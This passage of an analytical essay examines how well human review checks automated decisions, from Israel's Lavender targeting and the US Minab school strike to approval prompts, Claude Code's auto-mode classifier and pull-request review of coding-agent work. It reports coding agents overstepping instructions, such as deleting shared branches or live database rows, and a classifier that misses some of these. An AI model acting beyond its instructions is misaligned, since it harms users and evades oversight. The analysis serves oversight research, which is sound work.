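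Elliott used the pace of the bombing to estimate how long military lawyers could have spent on each target. The air force announced it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were available for targeting at any one time, which would give them about 17 minutes per target if they reviewed every one. Elliott doubts they could have reviewed the targets diligently at that pace, particularly amid national trauma and fury.

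Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because commanders learn to apply the law themselves. Elliott replied that Israel's own defence of its air campaign relied on legal review. Cox has a point about military practice in general, but Elliott's answer is fair in this case.

Another reason the bombing rate is weak evidence about Lavender is that, according to the sources, the army didn't let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale until more than a week after those 100 hours ended. Some of the early targets had also been in Israel's files for years. The pace makes hurried review likely, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a name from Lavender.

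Elliott's distinction also leaves some of the conflict unresolved. The sources said that the army had authorised the shortcut, not just that tired officers had cut corners, and that officers had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. The military says its directives required an independent examination. Both accounts could be true only if commanders gave permission that contradicted the written rules.

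A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University provides better evidence against the military's claim that it did not try to predict who was a terrorist. The head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, so this evidence does not depend on the memories of anonymous sources. The officer did not name Lavender, but three people familiar with Israel's systems later told the Post that Lavender scored people in the same way.

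### Permitted deaths

Correctly identifying every militant would still have left many civilians in danger, because the military was attacking people in their homes. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said that the limit later fell to five and then rose again, and that the lower limit made attacks much harder because families were often at home. By comparison, a US general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

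An invented example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose an air force bombs 100 houses, each containing one marked man and ten other people, all civilians, and 10% of the marked men are not militants. If everyone dies, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identity checks would cancel ten strikes and save 110 civilians, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900. If the air force instead refused to bomb any house with more than five civilians inside, it would cancel all 100 strikes.

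+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* uses interviews with legal and technical experts to argue that human decisions explain the deaths more than software does. Commanders chose to target junior members, to attack them at home and to accept more civilian casualties. Abraham's evidence largely supports this, but the software made those choices practical on a large scale. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day.

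The military disputes the casualty limits as well. It says a higher number meant only that a more senior officer had to make the decision and could still refuse, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). A New York Times investigation from December 2024 traced a change in these rules to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that the order let mid-ranking officers approve risking up to 20 civilian lives in an attack on low-ranking fighters.

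Requiring an officer's approval above a threshold does little to limit strikes if the officer almost never refuses. The military says commanders cancelled numerous strikes because of the risk to civilians, but it has not said what share of proposed strikes that was, so outsiders cannot tell how much the requirement limited them.

### Evidence since April 2024

The Post's investigation adds the most because it drew on its own interviews and documents. Two people said that the military had previously required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. These accounts support Abraham's claim about the male-only check, but they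 also suggest that practice varied, since some reviews lasted hours. The Post also found that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not know which ones needed more scrutiny.

Abraham's sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the military added everyone marked by Lavender to its tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, there was only a short period when officers both adopted the lists automatically and bombed junior targets in large numbers.

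Researchers have mostly had to study these systems from the outside. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about their paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the system's method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns from known members of a group and a mass of people whose status nobody has established. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers need a separate check to find out how many civilians the software marks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

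In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary featuring 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee says that Lavender had an error rate of 15% and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. People can have several phones, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 37,000 people. The newspaper criticises the film for omitting dates, places and second sources for some of its gravest claims, and for subtitles that make some statements more definite than the Hebrew.

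The military says that the interviewees generally knew only the early stages of targeting. The Guardian, which produced *NAZA*, replies that some took part in final authorisation, and that its reporters checked testimony against leaked classified documents and spoke to more than 100 sources. The Guardian has a stake in the film, and Abraham reported both the film and the 2024 investigation, so *NAZA* is weaker corroboration than the Post's work, though the Post's unnamed sources may also overlap with Abraham's.

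The 20-second figure, the count of 37,000 and the 10% error rate therefore still depend on anonymous sources, few of whom are likely to give their names. One intelligence officer spoke to the Post anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, and in October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for the authorities to identify and prosecute the soldiers in *NAZA*.

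## How did a reviewed American target list include a school in Minab?

The accounts from Gaza describe how officers handled thousands of names, but they seldom trace a single mistake from the software to the strike. An American attack in Iran can be traced that way, at least in outline. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were attacking a military base next door that had once included the school's site. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders normally review targets for American strikes, and several of them could have found out that the building was a school.

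The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN had published two reports in July. The officials and other insiders who described the failures to Bloomberg or CNN did so anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Satellite images that anyone can buy provide firm evidence of what the US could have known about the site, but what particular people did know is less certain.

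### How Maven prepares targets

The US military prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system's predecessor, Project Maven, began in 2017 as an effort to find militant hideouts in drone footage using computer vision, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is now a decision-support system that combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications, into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine separate systems.

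For example, an officer can ask Maven for all the missile batteries in an area and get a list ranked by strategic importance. Once the officer has picked a target, the software proposes which unit should attack it, by what route and with which munitions. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

In late 2024, Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, became part of the system. Sources differ on what it did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that language models scan and summarise documents for Maven and are far from able to make targeting decisions. Neither account links Claude to the school specifically.

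In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how well each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes in Maven, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. Assembling and ranking targets became faster, but that did not reduce the number of buildings whose current use had to be checked.

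US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, compared with Israel's 36 an hour at the start of its air campaign in Gaza. After 38 days the White House put the total at more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. These rates don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because the US had been compiling its list of Iranian sites for decades. But the officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Commanders could have used the hours that Maven saved for extra checks, but they seem to have had less time for checking than before.

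### An old record and a lost note

In 2013, satellite images showed the school and the base as a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News, which summarised one of CNN's reports. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. However, the main US targeting database still listed the building as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

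Whoever maintained the record had about a decade to correct it. At least one analyst noticed that something had changed and logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. The remarks never reached the people who approved the strike, and a commander who opened the official record in 2026 would not have seen them. Nobody has publicly explained why the analyst did not get the official record changed, or said whether they tried.

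Analysts had another chance to catch the error when they updated the target list for the war. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old and that the analysts ran out of time to update it all. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that they began with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for finding targets, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but less sense for deciding whether a target is lawful, because a military building can be converted into a school.

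Reviewers normally make a last check that each target is legitimate in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's military experts didn't know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The comparison is good at finding changes, but reviewers request it only after something has struck them as odd, and a reviewer who has an outdated description and no older photograph has little reason to be suspicious.

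Military lawyers also review the target list, and they would have removed a site they knew was a school. But if they worked from the official record, they were assessing an attack on what it listed as a military facility. More reviewers add little protection when they all rely on the same wrong entry.

The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so the missing information was not hard to find. If a basic internet search took two minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or a little over three hours for each of ten people. Some sites would need much longer, and many would have left no trace online, but a check that could have caught this mistake was feasible even in a rush.

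### The warnings

CNN's reporting suggests that senior commanders knew the target record was outdated, though its reviewers may not have. The Pentagon keeps target records in two databases, an older one called MIDB and an AI-powered platform called MARS that will eventually replace it. Both carried warnings that some of the Iranian records were old and needed another review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, despite such warnings. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", to get target lists ready for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the mistake.

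If this is right, the commanders' approval failed in a different way from the 20-second checks on Lavender's names. The commanders had the authority to hold back the strike and a written reason to do so. They were short of time mainly because of their own side's decisions. A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile may be about to hit it, whereas at Minab the US was starting the attack and could have struck the building a day later.

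Waiting would have been a military disadvantage, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on their list. That explains the hurry to attack the navy's bases and ships in general, but it is a weaker reason for hitting one building whose record was years out of date.

The number of records that carried a warning also matters, but CNN's sources didn't give one. A warning on one record in a hundred would draw attention to that target, but if most records had warnings, a commander would learn only that the list was old, and would have to either delay much of the operation or ignore the warnings. Since so much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, Minab may have been one of hundreds of flagged sites. Even then, commanders could have had staff re-check the flagged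 sites in towns first and leave isolated radar stations for later.

### The review that did not take place

The Pentagon once had about 200 people whose job was to look for this kind of problem. The Biden administration built up these civilian harm mitigation teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there, and develop less dangerous ways to carry out the strike.

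Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so planners could skip them without breaking a rule. Both causes mattered. If a review takes half an hour, one person would need more than 62 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets. Ten people would need a little over six days, but they could still review only the targets that planners showed them.

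Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. The team might have trusted the same database as everyone else. Still, a team mapping the civilians around a base is more likely to notice a school than one confirming that the base is there.

### Human error or too much trust in AI?

In the weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

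Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can process far more images and documents than human analysts can. AI might well have found the school if someone had told it to look. But the military already had software for comparing images, and there is no public evidence that anyone ran it on this site.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later were closer to the inquiry. They agreed that the data were old, but added that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

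Palantir says this was not Maven's job. According to a spokesperson, the company is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. If so, some officers were counting on a check that nobody had agreed to carry out, an easy mistake when many people share responsibility for a decision.

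Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests software can do part of the job that officers thought it was already doing, but it doesn't show that the new functions would have recognised the school. Nobody has published how many bad targets they miss.

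The two explanations are mostly compatible, since human error explains why the record was wrong and overreliance on AI may help explain why nobody corrected it in time. They conflict over Maven's role in selecting the site. Albergotti's sources suggest that people had put it on the list long before. According to Bloomberg, staff fed the misclassified site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

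Even if Bloomberg's version is right, the recommendation is weak evidence that the algorithm was faulty. Maven would have put the building high on the list even if it ranked targets perfectly, because the record showed a Revolutionary Guard facility and commanders wanted to cripple the Guard's navy. A careful human planner with the same record would probably have done the same. Verification failed because the building's use had changed and nobody compared the record with the building. The simplest automatic check, a warning that the data were old, seems to have worked.

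This judgement could change if the Pentagon publishes its report. The public accounts don't establish whether Maven also showed the database warnings to its users. If it did, officers approved a target despite warnings that gave them reason to doubt it. If it didn't, officers who expected Maven to flag stale data may have assumed the data were current because they saw no warning, and the software's design would deserve more of the blame.

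Maven also matters because it lets the military strike more targets, and so act on more of the errors in its database. If 1% of the records were wrong, an air force that struck 50 sites would probably hit one wrong target or none. With 1,000 sites it would hit about ten wrong targets, and with 13,000 about 130. To keep the number of mistakes from growing, the military would have to improve its checks as its target lists grew, but it had just dismissed most of the people who specialised in protecting civilians.

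### The dead and the investigations

Estimates of the number of dead differ somewhat:

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | More than 150 | About 120 |

The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It spent months identifying victims and established the names of 157, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. All 123 children among them were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child in the same attack.

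In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. The experts found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. They also concluded that the US had been reckless, not just negligent, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the report is not binding.

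The mission also said that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This explanation for the attack differs from the old database entry, though both may have contributed. The White House did not address the details. A spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

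Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were probably American, according to Bloomberg, and within a week the first two stages of the standard damage assessment pointed to the same conclusion. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which is unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, according to sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

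A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation had replaced this stage so that no agency involved in the strike would examine it. That reason has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran at the time and could have used the information to avoid repeating the mistake.

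The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The US official attributed the delay since then to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained in May that the US had acknowledged such mistakes quickly in the past, even before working out how to prevent them, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but he doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report.

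In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence policy bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the Armed Services Committee. That deadline would have little force as long as the Pentagon maintained that its investigation was unfinished. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release. Two weeks after the elections, Congress had still not agreed on a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), summarising an Atlantic article, reported that there was still no official explanation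 of the strike.

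## How much do programmers check before a coding agent acts?

Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published how often its reviewers reject a proposed target. Software companies log most approvals automatically, so there are much better figures on how often programmers stop a coding agent's mistakes.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands itself. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page, the agent reads the code, changes some files, runs tests, and may install a missing component or query a database. A person can check this work at two points. Before an action such as running a command, the agent can show a permission prompt and wait for an answer. Once the fix is finished, it goes to colleagues as a pull request, a proposal to merge the changed code into the version everyone shares. They can comment,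 ask for changes or approve it.

Reviewing the pull request can keep a bad fix out of the shop's software, but it can't restore a database that the agent deleted while working on the fix. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of such incidents at the company and describes some in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, which a colleague reading the finished code would not have noticed. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

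### How users skip the prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That can mean hundreds of prompts a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer complained that this defeats the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users can avoid the clicking in several ways:

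| Setting | What the person approves | What checks the other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Every file change and command | Nothing else is needed |
| Allow-rule | Whatever the rule does not cover | Only rules that forbid particular actions |
| Bypass | Nothing | Only rules that forbid particular actions |
| Auto mode | Some of the actions that a classifier has blocked | The classifier, a separate AI model, for riskier actions |

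The programmer is in the loop for each action in manual mode. In bypass mode, the programmer is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop after walking away.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written an allow-rule for commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because an interpreter will run any program the agent gives it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

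Users who do get approval prompts often have little information to judge them by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. The study examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

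Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check permission prompts. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so programmers who approve most routine prompts might still check dangerous ones more closely. However, people tend to overstate their diligence, and a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully.

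### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it has been the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can inspect and undo such edits later. Riskier actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no result and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass processes the same information at greater length and may allow the action.

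After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

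### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic defended the new default with data on how users respond to the permission prompts that auto mode replaces. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude can present before it starts work.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The 39% figure for plans still suggests that users are willing to refuse Claude when they are shown something they can understand and have an opinion about.

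Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by using a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

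Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two had stopped, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

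If either a human refusal or a classifier block is enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding the human raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas adding the classifier to the human raises it by 76 points.

The human adds so little partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6.

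This calculation combines two separate sets of decisions, and Anthropic didn't test people and the classifier working together. Programmers may check an action less carefully if they know software has already vetted it, or more carefully if they see only a few doubtful cases.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits what psychologists know about people watching for rare events. But part of it could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the planted prompt's position was random, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

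### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no personal stake in the code. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do any damage. A programmer connected to a company's live database has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

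Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was evaluating its own product. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It hasn't published how many different commands it planted or how many harmless commands the testers refused. The classifier's 89% may also overstate how well it works, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases.

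Even considerable bias would not close the gap between the testers and the classifier. To match the classifier, programmers working on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands at six and a half times the testers' rate. At four times the testers' rate, they would still miss nearly half.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

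Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting deliberate attacks.

The study measured how users typically click, so it provides little evidence about a careful engineer who reads each command before changing an important system. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode for such changes and verifying each action by hand. Someone who checks a few dozen important actions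 is more likely to stay alert than someone prompted for every action.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

An independent experiment casts some doubt on that hope, at least for people without technical training. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

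| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People did far better here than Anthropic's testers, probably because the session was short and they could understand what they were approving. Some of the approvals were also reasonable, since one of the seven unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Excluding that call, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the unrequested ones.

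People who saw fewer prompts spent longer on each one but did not refuse more often. The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, and participants then approved 142 of the 308 prompts, or 46%. They spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who had to approve everything.

Letting people write their own rules worked worst. They could tell the assistant to always allow a type of action, never allow it, or ask first, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone after the initial random assignment.

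These results matter for auto mode because if the classifier blocks an action and the agent then asks for permission, the user decides whether to allow it. But Anthropic planted its test command among routine prompts, so the experiment didn't measure how people respond when a prompt appears because something may be wrong.

### Reviewing the finished code

A programmer who lets an agent work unattended for hours can still read the result before anyone uses it. This is a better opportunity for judgement than a one-line approval prompt because the programmer can see the whole change and take as long as necessary, but the amount of code makes careful review difficult.

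The most detailed evidence comes from one software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer did roughly double, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

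| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed at least as much in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares hold for early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

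Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who took up AI. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. An undiscovered security hole, for example, does not lead to a revert. Still, reverts should have risen if the lost human reviews had been catching many obvious faults. Either automated reviewers and tests caught those faults instead, or the human reviews had not been catching many. The second is plausible because, even at the start, humans approved about half of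 all pull requests without comment. Some of those reviewers will have read the code closely and found nothing to criticise, but the records don't distinguish them from reviewers who just clicked to approve.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. People seem to examine AI-written code at least as thoroughly when they review it, but they review a smaller share of all code.

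### Unreviewed changes in public projects

In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and often propose changes, many agent-written pull requests have no recorded review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
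| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

A person took part in the recorded review of only about 16% of the pull requests. The true share that somebody looked at must be higher, because maintainers can read a pull request and accept or close it without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is surprising, because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break.

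The gap in review rates between AI-written and other code is smaller in projects run by AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations. The rate was about 80% for changes with no trace of AI and typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with one. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that difference, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. The rate was below 30% for people who run whole fleets of agents. It was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't fully explain the low rate.

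### Amazon adds a senior reviewer

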